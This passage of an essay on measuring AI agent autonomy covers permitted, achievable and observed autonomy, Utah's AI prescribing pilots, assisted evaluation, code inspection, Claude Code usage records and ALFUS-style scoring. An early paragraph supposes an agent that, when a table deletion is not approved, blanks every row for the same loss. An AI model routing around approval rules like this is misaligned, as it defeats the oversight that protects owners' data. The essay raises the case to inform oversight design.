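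The developer of such an agent can't make it ask at the right moments just by choosing level 3 or 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale. The developer could make the software request approval for every email, which requires no judgement from the agent but takes more of the owner's time. Morris and colleagues also treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability that benchmarks should test. An agent that rarely asks questions may need little help, or it may fail to recognise when it needs help.

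Highly capable agents cause a different problem because they can find ways around their limits. In Feng and colleagues' level 4 example, the agent needs a key to use an analysis tool. If the user doesn't supply one, the agent changes the analysis so that it no longer needs the tool. This is helpful, but an agent could use the same skill to avoid an approval rule. Suppose the migration agent needs approval to delete a table but can edit rows freely. If nobody approves the deletion, a less capable agent might stop, but a highly capable one could blank every row instead and cause the same loss.

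A limit that the developer hasn't changed may therefore become less effective as the agent improves. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the software around it, its tools and its environment, and an overly permissive tool can make even a well-trained model exploitable. In the migration example, restricting the agent to a copy of the database would protect the original records better than a rule about one command.

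### Permitted, achievable and observed autonomy

Permitted autonomy is how independently designers or users allow an agent to work, while observed autonomy is how independently it works in use. The two can differ, as the example of the careless approver showed. Achievable autonomy is the most independence at which the agent still succeeds at a stated rate. Distinguishing these three resolves much of the disagreement about capability, although none of the frameworks above defines all three in this way.

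Two earlier papers draw a similar distinction. *Separating Capability from Permission* gives an agent one level for its inherent capability and another for the autonomy an organisation allows it. The capability level informs and caps the allowed level but does not determine it. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates capabilities, permissions and behaviour. Achievable autonomy differs from capability as both papers define it, because it refers to a particular job and a required success rate.

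Suppose a company tests its database migration agent on 100 copies of a database. The agent succeeds 97 times when a person approves each deletion and 90 times when it works alone. If the company requires 95 successes, the agent can achieve only the level with approvals, but if 85 are enough, it can also achieve the level without them. A new model then succeeds 96 times alone, which raises the agent's achievable autonomy under the stricter requirement. Its permitted autonomy stays the same until the company stops requiring a person to approve deletions.

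Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is independent of capability is therefore right about permitted autonomy and wrong about achievable autonomy. Observed autonomy depends on both, and on what people do. The frameworks mix these meanings:

| Source | Permitted | Achievable | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The definition of autonomy and the five user roles | The proposed test, which looks for the least help an agent needs to reach a set success rate | Not defined |
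| Morris and colleagues | The level that designers and users choose | The levels that capability unlocks | Not defined |
| Huang and colleagues | The independence that "can be allowed" | The abilities that make a system independent | The share of the mission that operators spend interacting with the system |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | The allowed autonomy level | In part, through the highest allowed level for each level of capability | Not defined |

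Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy does not quite match their proposed test for it. If a developer installed a better model and kept every approval rule, the agent's autonomy would stay the same under the definition but could rise under the test.

Some evidence on observed autonomy comes from Anthropic's measurements of how long Claude Code, a programming agent, worked in each turn. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have come in sharp jumps if autonomy depended only on the model's capability, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks.

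The smooth rise is only moderate evidence, since users may adopt a new model gradually. The later decline is stronger evidence. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied group of users was one reason for the decline. If so, observed autonomy fell even though the agent had not become less capable.

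The same study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. It bases this partly on a five-hour time horizon from METR, but that figure is measured in human working time and at a 50% success rate. With the $\beta$ of 0.7 used earlier, the horizon shrinks to about 16 minutes at 95% success. Users who need 95% reliability may already be giving the agent all the latitude it can handle.

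### Utah's prescribing pilots

A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 changes the amount of human involvement while the system's task stays the same. Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it chooses from preapproved treatments on the basis of face images and structured clinical data. It offers adults only topical treatments and does not cover severe acne. The pilot has three stages:

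- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them all afterwards.
- In the last stage, a physician reviews only a sample afterwards.

Accounts differ on how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports two physicians for each approval in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample each month in the third. In that last stage, a physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

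The software could be equally capable in all three stages, but its permitted autonomy rises when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. The later change from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample reduces the physicians' work but doesn't give the software new power to act, because in both stages the patient can have the prescription before a physician sees it.

Applied literally, Feng and colleagues' levels do not capture these changes. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the patient, who answers the same questions and takes the same face scan in every stage. The physician's role changes, so a description of the pilot's autonomy has to include people other than the user.

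ABC News reports that the pilot's software can advance a stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, there are no serious adverse events and the state approves in writing. Good results are therefore necessary for more autonomy but not sufficient. They are also limited evidence of safety, because if one patient in a hundred had a serious adverse event, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so if the first began on 5 October, the last can't begin before late December.

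An earlier Utah pilot of Doctronic's software, which renews existing prescriptions, shows that regulators may withhold permission to act alone while they gather evidence. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can renew that class by itself, and that about 10% of later renewals receive a safety review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that a practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after the launch. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but considered it too early for firm conclusions.

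The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of staged design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as the software moves towards independent action. This is accurate for the later stages, since a 10% sample leaves nine out of ten ordinary cases unreviewed. Whether that is dangerous depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how serious they are, which the stage with full review is supposed to establish. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also require changes to the Doctronic pilot later if it observes risks.

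In Utah, the company's design only partly determines how much autonomy is permitted. The state must approve each increase in autonomy in the acne pilot, and federal law may limit what it can approve. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Gerke asked whether the acne software is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether an AI tool may issue such a prescription at all.

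## How an agent's autonomy can be measured

An agent's permitted, achievable and observed autonomy need different evidence. For example, the rules of Utah's acne pilot state when a physician has to approve a prescription, but they don't show how well the software would do without a physician or how carefully the physicians check its work. An evaluator can test how much help an agent needs, inspect how its developers built it, or study records of its use.

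| Method | What the evaluator examines | Kind of autonomy it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted evaluation | Success on test tasks with increasing amounts of help | Achievable |
| Code inspection | Settings that control the agent's actions and its contact with people | Permitted |
| Records of use | What agents and their users did | Observed |

### Assisted evaluation

On an ordinary benchmark, an agent works alone and is scored on the share of tasks it completes. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user helps the agent. The user, who can be a person or another AI agent, records all the help given. The aim is to find the least user involvement needed for the agent's success rate to reach a threshold, T.

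The procedure has up to five rounds:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as the user of a level 4 agent does.
3. If it still falls short, the user also answers questions and gives advice, as the user of a level 3 agent does.
4. In the fourth round the user shares the work, and in the fifth the user directs it.

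The evaluator then assigns a level based on the record of what the user did in the successful round. Five rounds take a lot of resources, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be. If the agent succeeds, it gets less help in the next round, and if it fails, it gets more.

Suppose an evaluator sets T at 80% and gives an agent 100 tasks. The agent completes 55 of them alone, 72 with approvals and 84 with consultation, which puts it at level 3. Its developer then installs a better model but keeps the tools, prompts and approval settings. The new version completes 85 tasks alone, which puts it at level 5, although nobody changed how it is meant to involve its user. The test therefore measures the autonomy an agent can achieve, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a design decision.

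The level also depends on T. With the original model, the agent would be at level 5 if T were 50% and level 4 if T were 70%. Chance also affects the measured success rate, so an agent that completes 84 of 100 tasks could have a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 90%. Publishing all three success rates would let readers apply a different threshold and see how close the result was.

The example uses the average over all tasks, but Feng and colleagues' wording requires the agent to reach T on every main task. An agent that averages 85% because it succeeds every time on most tasks and fails every time on the rest would not reach level 5 under that rule. METR's GPT-5 agent had mixed results like these on tasks of similar length, so the choice of rule could often change the level.

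An agent's design does affect the result if software enforces the approvals. If the agent can't delete a table until someone clicks a button, it can't finish a job that involves deletions when nobody is there. It fails the first round and gets level 4 at most, however good the model is. Level 4 could then mean either that the agent makes too many mistakes alone or that its developer never lets it work alone. An evaluator could find out which by repeating the first round on a test copy with every approval granted automatically.

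The measured level also depends on the helper's skill. If an expert's advice raises the success rate to 84% but a novice's raises it only to 76%, the same agent is at level 3 with the expert and lower with the novice. An AI helper is cheaper and more consistent than a person, but may supply information that the agent's real users don't have.

The shortcut of starting in the middle also assumes that more help never makes the result worse. But Feng and colleagues defend some level 5 agents by arguing that users can introduce errors. Suppose an agent succeeds 82% of the time alone but only 75% of the time when a confused user rejects some of its correct actions. An evaluator who starts with approvals would see it fail, add more help, and never discover that it does better alone.

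*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for chemistry, avoids some of these problems by reporting two numbers in addition to a level. One is the mandatory human-intervention rate:

$$R_{\rm H} = \frac{N_{\rm gate}}{N_{\rm decision}}$$

The intervention rate is $N_{\rm gate}/N_{\rm decision}$, where $N_{\rm decision}$ is the number of consequential decisions in a workflow and $N_{\rm gate}$ is the number of points at which a person has to intervene. If a database migration involves four consequential decisions and the software requires approval for three, the rate is 75%. The completion rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes its work cycle. A better model would raise the completion rate and leave the intervention rate at 75%, so a reader could tell an improvement in the agent from a change in its permissions. The intervention rate still depends on someone's judgement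 about which decisions are consequential.

Feng and colleagues outlined assisted evaluation but did not run one. In a related experiment, described in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) set the level of autonomy in advance by prompting agents to behave at each of Feng and colleagues' five levels, then measured the results. The agents played the beer distribution game, a simulation in which each company in a supply chain decides how much stock to order. Trumpler and colleagues also developed an autonomy score based on records of three kinds of interaction: delegation, where someone hands the agent a task; consultation, where the agent seeks information or approval; and collaboration, where both work on the same task.

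An agent's autonomy was only weakly linked to its company's costs. Companies nearer the producer did better with more autonomous agents, while those nearer the customer did worse. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is "orthogonal to capability", meaning that the two can vary independently. The experiment does support the claim that a developer can change an agent's autonomy through its instructions. But costs in one game are a narrow measure of capability, and the opposite effects at the two ends of the supply chain could partly cancel out, making the overall link look weak.

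Other researchers combine independence and success in one score. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a language model rate how independently an agent completed a workflow, from 1 for "did not complete" to 5 for "autonomous completion". The rating allows an agent to ask for essential information that only the user has, which is sensible because even a skilled agent can't guess a delivery address. But a score of 1 doesn't show whether the agent failed alone or despite constant help.

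### Inspecting the code

An evaluator can inspect an agent's orchestration code to learn what the developer allows it to do, without running the agent. Orchestration code is the software that passes information between a language model, its tools and its users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents.

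Three researchers scored each application on five criteria. Two of these, actions and environment, determine the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The table gives the meaning of each score and, in brackets, how many of the ten applications received it.

| Criterion | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
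| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host computer (2) | Access to the internet and the host computer (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Interactions between agents follow a fixed order (2) | Flexible, but with a limit on their number (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
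| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Many of the scores each depend on a single setting. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three scores for the human in the loop. Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protective container. The people who choose a framework's defaults may therefore influence the autonomy of many agents that others build.

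Only some of the criteria measure independence from people. The criteria for actions and environment describe what the agent can affect, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency. Turning off the logs makes an agent harder to supervise but doesn't change which decisions it makes alone. The criteria for orchestration and the human in the loop come closest to measuring permitted autonomy.

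An inspector can misjudge an agent's autonomy even when a setting is clear. An AutoGen agent with human input set to "always" asks for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. The setting can also differ between parts of one application. Cihon and colleagues gave an application called Dream Team the highest autonomy score for the human in the loop, although they also describe one of its sub-agents as requiring a human. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Their scale does not distinguish between those actions.

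Inspecting an agent without running it takes few resources and avoids the risk that a test run will do damage. It can find problems before anyone uses the agent, and evaluators could apply it to many agents or versions. But it can't show how the agent behaves in an unfamiliar environment or responds to a particular user. Feng and colleagues accept inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it misses the interactions that determine the user's role. For example, an inspector can read a prompt that tells an agent to ask before doing anything consequential, but can't tell whether the model will follow it at the right moments.

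Inspectors also need access to the code. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 are entirely closed source. Its researchers therefore worked from public documents, and from demonstrations and accounts where they could get them, without testing how the agents behaved. They gave most products a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent is at levels 2 to 4, and the browser agent Perplexity Comet is at levels 4 and 5. HubSpot's Breeze is at levels 1 to 3 while a business designs an agent and at level 5 when events trigger the finished agent. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval, so a product's documentation may not show how much autonomy a particular customer permits.

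### Whether raters agree

An autonomy level is of little use if two evaluators assign different levels to the same agent. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The overall value was 0.64, which they call substantial agreement. Agreement was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes the agent's possible actions harder to find in the code.

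However, the low kappa for actions exaggerates the disagreement. Eight of the ten applications received the same score, so raters would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. If the individual ratings were distributed like the final scores, two raters would have agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 84% on the human in the loop, which is a small difference with ten applications.

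*The 2025 AI Agent Index* provides less evidence about agreement between annotators. A second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries and found discrepancies in 37, which the annotators resolved by discussion. The entries include release dates, prices and company details as well as autonomy levels. The second annotator also reviewed existing answers instead of rating the products independently, which probably increased agreement.

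*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of an open language model, asked its contributors to rate how autonomously AI had worked on different parts of the project. Its five levels run from helping with individual steps to choosing research objectives and coordinating work across stages. The report warns that independence on a narrow subtask doesn't imply the same independence across a category of tasks, and that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better results. Contributors have first-hand knowledge of their work that an outside inspector lacks, but they may differ on what counts as a consequential decision.

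### Grading a machine without its mission

Military engineers had earlier tried to grade unmanned systems from their components. Durst and Gray of the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center, with Trentini, proposed a model for grading ground vehicles this way in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011). They called the result non-contextual autonomy potential (NCAP) and extended it to unmanned systems in general in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013).

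Contextual models of autonomy require field testing. Each score applies only to a particular mission and environment, so a new mission means more tests. *Autonomy levels*, a roboticlab.eu teaching page on autonomous systems, says that ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) offers no way to test every possible mission, and that its scales and rules for combining metrics are unsettled.

*Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Hertel, Donald and colleagues, 2021) describes NCAP, which divides a machine's operation into perception, modelling, planning and execution. A drone that only collects sensor data while a person flies it is at level 0. If it uses the data to build a model, for example by detecting objects, it is at level 1. At level 2 it also generates plans, though a person may have to choose one, and at level 3 it carries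 out its plan without human help. The washing machine would probably get a low level because it neither models its surroundings nor plans.

NCAP rates a machine's autonomy level separately from its performance. According to roboticlab.eu, a system that fails its mission completely, but without human help, has the same level as one that succeeds. Assisted evaluation would give them different levels because it requires a certain success rate. NCAP therefore measures which functions a machine can carry out by itself. It doesn't fully measure achievable autonomy, and it doesn't measure permitted autonomy, since an operator can still choose to fly a level 3 drone by hand.

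A second NCAP score covers the quality of the components. Hertel and colleagues calculated it for seven small drones from ten features, including flight time, weight, camera resolution and number of sensors, and tried five ways of combining them. With equal weights, one drone came last by three methods and second by another. A drone at level 0 came second or third by every method, while one at level 3 never came higher than fifth. Long flight time and a good camera make a drone more useful, but no less dependent on its operator. The original NCAP nevertheless added the two scores, while Hertel and colleagues plotted them on separate axes.

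Leaving out the mission makes NCAP easier to apply, but a commander can't use the result to decide which machine to send. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014) adds the mission back with a measure called mission performance potential, which predicts how well a system will perform a given set of missions at a given level of autonomy. Durst and colleagues calculated it for a drone that had to track a target and compared the prediction with field tests. The measure allows for more autonomy making performance worse, but it requires some of the mission information that NCAP was meant to avoid needing.

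Code inspection has a similar advantage and weakness. An inspector can establish that an agent is able to delete files without asking for permission, even before anyone decides what job to give it. But someone has to run the agent on that job to find out how often it would delete the wrong files.

### Records of agents in use

People normally inspect and test an agent before using it for real work. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) argued that all existing measures applied only during design or testing, and outlined one that would predict a system's autonomy level from its visible actions. Companies that run language-model agents have more direct evidence, because their records can show when an agent stopped and when a person intervened.

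Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the turn lengths given earlier, drew such records from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Claude Code provided whole sessions, including samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions. The API provided 998,481 individual tool calls, which Anthropic could not link into sessions.

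The study measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. This measure is close to the "neglect tolerance" that Huang and colleagues suggested for robots. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The rise to more than 45 minutes described earlier therefore reflects only the most ambitious uses. As with the ALFUS time share, a faster agent appears less autonomous on this measure.

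More experienced users approved fewer individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may have taken time to change the setting. A selection effect could also contribute. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

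Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but if experienced users' turns were also longer, each turn allowed more time for an interruption. Counting interruptions per minute of work would better test whether they watched more closely.

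This way of working doesn't fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' levels. A person who approves nothing in advance but can stop and redirect the agent isn't an approver, but has more control than an observer, who can only switch it off. We can tell from the records that the person has changed how they supervise, but not whether they have less influence on the result.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The reasons for its stops help to show what kind of help it sought:

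| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

The agent stopped to offer choices or clarify requests in 48% of the stops, which resembles consultation at level 3. It stopped to ask for access or approval in 23%, which resembles level 4. One product can therefore work at several levels, and its records can show how often each occurs, but not whether the agent asked at the right times. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in some of those cases the agent perhaps should have asked first.

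Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval for every action, arguing that this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The change in experienced users' behaviour somewhat supports this advice, but the study doesn't compare how many serious mistakes each kind of supervision catches. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer required approvals. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These results are encouraging, but sessions weren't randomly assigned to more or less supervision, so better models or easier tasks could explain both changes.

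### Scores made by a model

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude score each tool call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. The scores in between had no fixed criteria. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

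Like a washing machine, automated checks on the health of computer systems combine high autonomy with low risk, averaging 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both. One that did involved hiding code that steals access keys, and it scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests rather than real attacks.

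Claude also classified 73% of the tool calls as having a human in the loop and only 0.8% as irreversible. The share with human involvement was 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. However, a customer may review an agent's work in another system that Anthropic can't see.

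Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, so they could check the scores only against internal data. Using the same family of models to act and to score may also hide some risks. If Claude doesn't recognise that an action is dangerous when taking it, it may also miss the danger when scoring it. Having a different company's model score a sample would help reveal such errors, and having people score it would help more.

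The sample is also limited to one company's models, and almost half of the API calls came from software engineering, where people can often test the result by running it. Sampling by tool call gives more weight to long jobs, since a program that needs a thousand edits counts two hundred times as much as a booking that needs five actions. The percentages of Claude's actions therefore can't be read as percentages of agents or jobs.

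A later Anthropic study examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct Claude Code through complex work. It covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better suited to comparing users than to tracking how one person's supervision changes. It is also limited to the same company's programming agent, so it can't show whether people supervise other developers' agents, or agents that do other kinds of work, in the same way.

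## One grade or a separate score for each dimension

An evaluator can score an agent on how complex its task is, how difficult its environment is and how little it relies on people, then report the three scores separately or combine them into one grade. One grade is easier to write into a contract or a law, but two very different agents can receive the same grade. The ALFUS group faced this choice twice, first with the metrics within a single axis and then with the three axes.

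### How ALFUS calculates a score

Once evaluators have divided a mission into tasks and subtasks, they score each lowest-level subtask on every metric that applies. They average those scores to get one score for each subtask. Then they average the subtask scores to score the task above them, and continue upward until the whole mission has a score. They can give some metrics or subtasks more weight than others.

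The group designed a spreadsheet to do this arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues show part of it for a mission to reconnoitre a route. One of the lowest-level subtasks is moving to a standoff position. It scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, and the spreadsheet combines them like this:

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

A standard weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, instead of the number of metrics, and give about 7.09. The difference matters most at the top of the scale. If the subtask scored 10 on both metrics, the spreadsheet's formula would give 11, above the scale's maximum, while the standard formula would give 10.

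The example also breaks the volume's rule that weights can only be zero or one until the group agrees on guidelines. With both weights at one, the subtask scores 7. The group had considered several other kinds of weight, including a normal value raised or lowered by some percentage, which would explain the 1.2. It had also asked whether the weights should add to one. If they did, and evaluators added the weighted scores, no result could exceed 10.

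Even a correct average can hide a difficult step that the agent must complete to do the job. The invoice fault described earlier has four subtasks and nine steps, and the only difficult step is editing the date calculation. Suppose the edit scores 8 for complexity and the other eight steps score 2 each. The subtask containing the edit averages 5, the other three average 2, and the whole job scores 2.75. A job with no difficult step would score 2, which is not much lower, yet an agent that can't do the edit can't do this job. If the evaluator listed the edit as a separate subtask, the score would rise to 3.2 even though the work was the same.

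Huang and colleagues think a weighted average is adequate in many situations, but they describe one in which the lower score should count instead. The metrics for mission complexity include perception and tactical behaviour. A robot that perceives very little probably can't carry out complex tactics, however well it plans them. If it scored 2 for perception and 8 for tactics, an average of 5 would overstate how complex a mission it could manage. The minimum suits this case because tactical behaviour depends on perception. Huang and colleagues add that a maximum may suit other cases. The invoice job could be one, since it is at least as hard as its hardest step.

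### Three systems with the same total

Huang and colleagues also ask whether a designer could trade one axis against another. They give three combinations of scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence, each of which adds up to 15. The table shows the total and lowest score for each combination, and how the total changes if one axis counts double.

| Task, environment, independence | Sum | Minimum | Task doubled | Environment doubled | Independence doubled |
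|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 7, 2, 6 | 15 | 2 | 22 | 17 | 21 |

The (5, 5, 5) system handles moderately complex missions in moderately difficult environments, with a fair amount of human help. The (2, 5, 8) system handles simple missions almost alone. The (7, 2, 6) system handles complex missions with little help, but only in an easy environment. Each set of scores adds up to 15, but few buyers would treat the systems as interchangeable. The group left open whether the sum was a useful indicator.

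The minimum distinguishes the (5, 5, 5) system from the others, but it gives the same grade to a system limited to simple missions and one limited to simple surroundings. The group suggested taking the minimum only for metrics within one axis, and it works less well across all three axes. If a job requires at least 6 for the task, 2 for the environment and 5 for independence, the (7, 2, 6) system qualifies but the (5, 5, 5) system doesn't, despite its higher minimum.

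Weights don't solve the problem, because the ranking depends on which weights are chosen. The (7, 2, 6) system comes first if the task counts double, and the (2, 5, 8) system comes first if independence does. The group expected each programme to set weights according to what was critical for it, so two programmes could follow the method correctly and still give the same robot different grades.

An appendix to the volume nevertheless tries out a single grade. It scores each of the three axes from 0 to 3 and adds the scores, which assumes that every step on every axis is worth the same. It reserves a grade of 10 for the highest level of autonomy. A washing machine might score 3 for independence and 0 on the other two axes, for a grade of 3. That is more reasonable than a grade near the top of the scale, but a robot that scores 1 on each axis also gets a 3. The 64 possible combinations of scores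 produce only ten different totals, and twelve combinations add up to 5.

The group generally thought a single index was oversimplified. Huang and colleagues keep it in their diagram of the framework's layers, but in grey. They suggest using the separate levels as minimum requirements for a system. They also raise the possibility of a database of tasks with a score for each axis, which someone could use to find a system whose scores match a given situation. This matching doesn't need weights, because the user compares each score with the requirement for that axis.

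### Overlapping axes and the ant

Adding the axes together also assumes that they measure different things, and the group was not sure that they do. A mission always takes place in some environment, and the environment matters only because of the mission. Huang and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two. In a rescue, an ocean thousands of miles away is irrelevant, while the rubble pile is where the robot operates. The victims under the rubble are part of the environment, but they are also the objects of the mission. The group had no rule for where the environment ends and the mission begins.

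An evaluator who counts the same fact under both headings raises the total twice. Suppose other developers are changing the code that a coding agent has to repair. Their changes make the environment more dynamic, but if the agent must reconcile the different versions, they also make the task more complex. An evaluator who adds 2 points to each axis for this adds 4 to the total. Someone who sees the separate scores can at least ask whether both increases have the same cause. The group considered combining mission and environment into one axis, which would avoid the double counting, but a complex task in an easy environment could then receive the same score as an easy task in a difficult one.

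The workshop question about the ant and the robot raised another unsettled problem, how to compare different systems. One approach is to grade every system on the same scale, so an ant and a robot can both be at the highest level of independence. The other is to compare systems only with others of their kind, so an ant's score can't be compared with a robot's.

Huang and colleagues ask whether a universal scale should give a ground vehicle a lower score because it can't fly, and whether an amphibious vehicle should score higher than one that works only on land or only on water. They lean towards comparisons within a context, and list possible groupings by type of vehicle, environment, size, mission or programme. They don't settle how narrow the groups should be.

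This problem is worse for language-model agents because many of them have no fixed job. The group considered averaging a system's levels over all the missions it performs, but recognised that this could mean analysing every mission in every environment, which would take enormous effort. That analysis might be possible for a mine-clearing robot, but not for an agent that accepts any request a user can type. An evaluator therefore has to score such an agent on a named task in a named setting.

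### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the choice of weights by reporting four scores side by side. Their agentic profile consists of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The scales for autonomy and efficacy appeared earlier. The other two run as follows:

| Level | Goal complexity: what the agent can pursue | Generality: where the agent can work |
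|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | A single goal, fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | A complex goal that it breaks into subgoals | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
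| 5 | Goals that it generates itself, without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

They scored four systems in April 2025, including AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and a version of ChatGPT that could only converse. The two language models are long out of date, but the scores show how the profiles work.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
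|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without supervision but relies on people to start and end games and deal with technical problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same score because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. A scale of autonomy alone would give a Go program and an assistant that can operate a web browser the same grade, even though they are two levels apart on each of the other three dimensions.

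Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect each dimension to a different safeguard. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy indicates how much harm the safety measures have to prevent. Goal complexity affects how people can check the work. A summary can be compared with one that a person wrote, but checking a long plan with competing aims may require tools for inspecting the model's reasoning. Generality helps determine whether rules for one sector are enough.

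Adding up the scores would lose this information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 13 and the Waymo car 14, so they would seem to need similar treatment. The car can injure people directly but only drives, so road-safety rules cover most of what it does. Claude has less direct effect on the world but works in many fields, so no single sector's rules would cover it.

A second evaluator could reasonably disagree with some of the individual scores. AlphaGo gets a lower score for goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5 because it has only one goal, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel elsewhere use the vast number of possible Go games to illustrate complexity. The scale seems to measure how many parts a goal has more than how hard it is to achieve. AlphaGo's efficacy score is also debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit it with complete mastery of its domain, and comprehensive control of a simulated environment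 would earn a 3 in their matrix, but they give it a 1 because it can't change the rules or affect anything outside the game.

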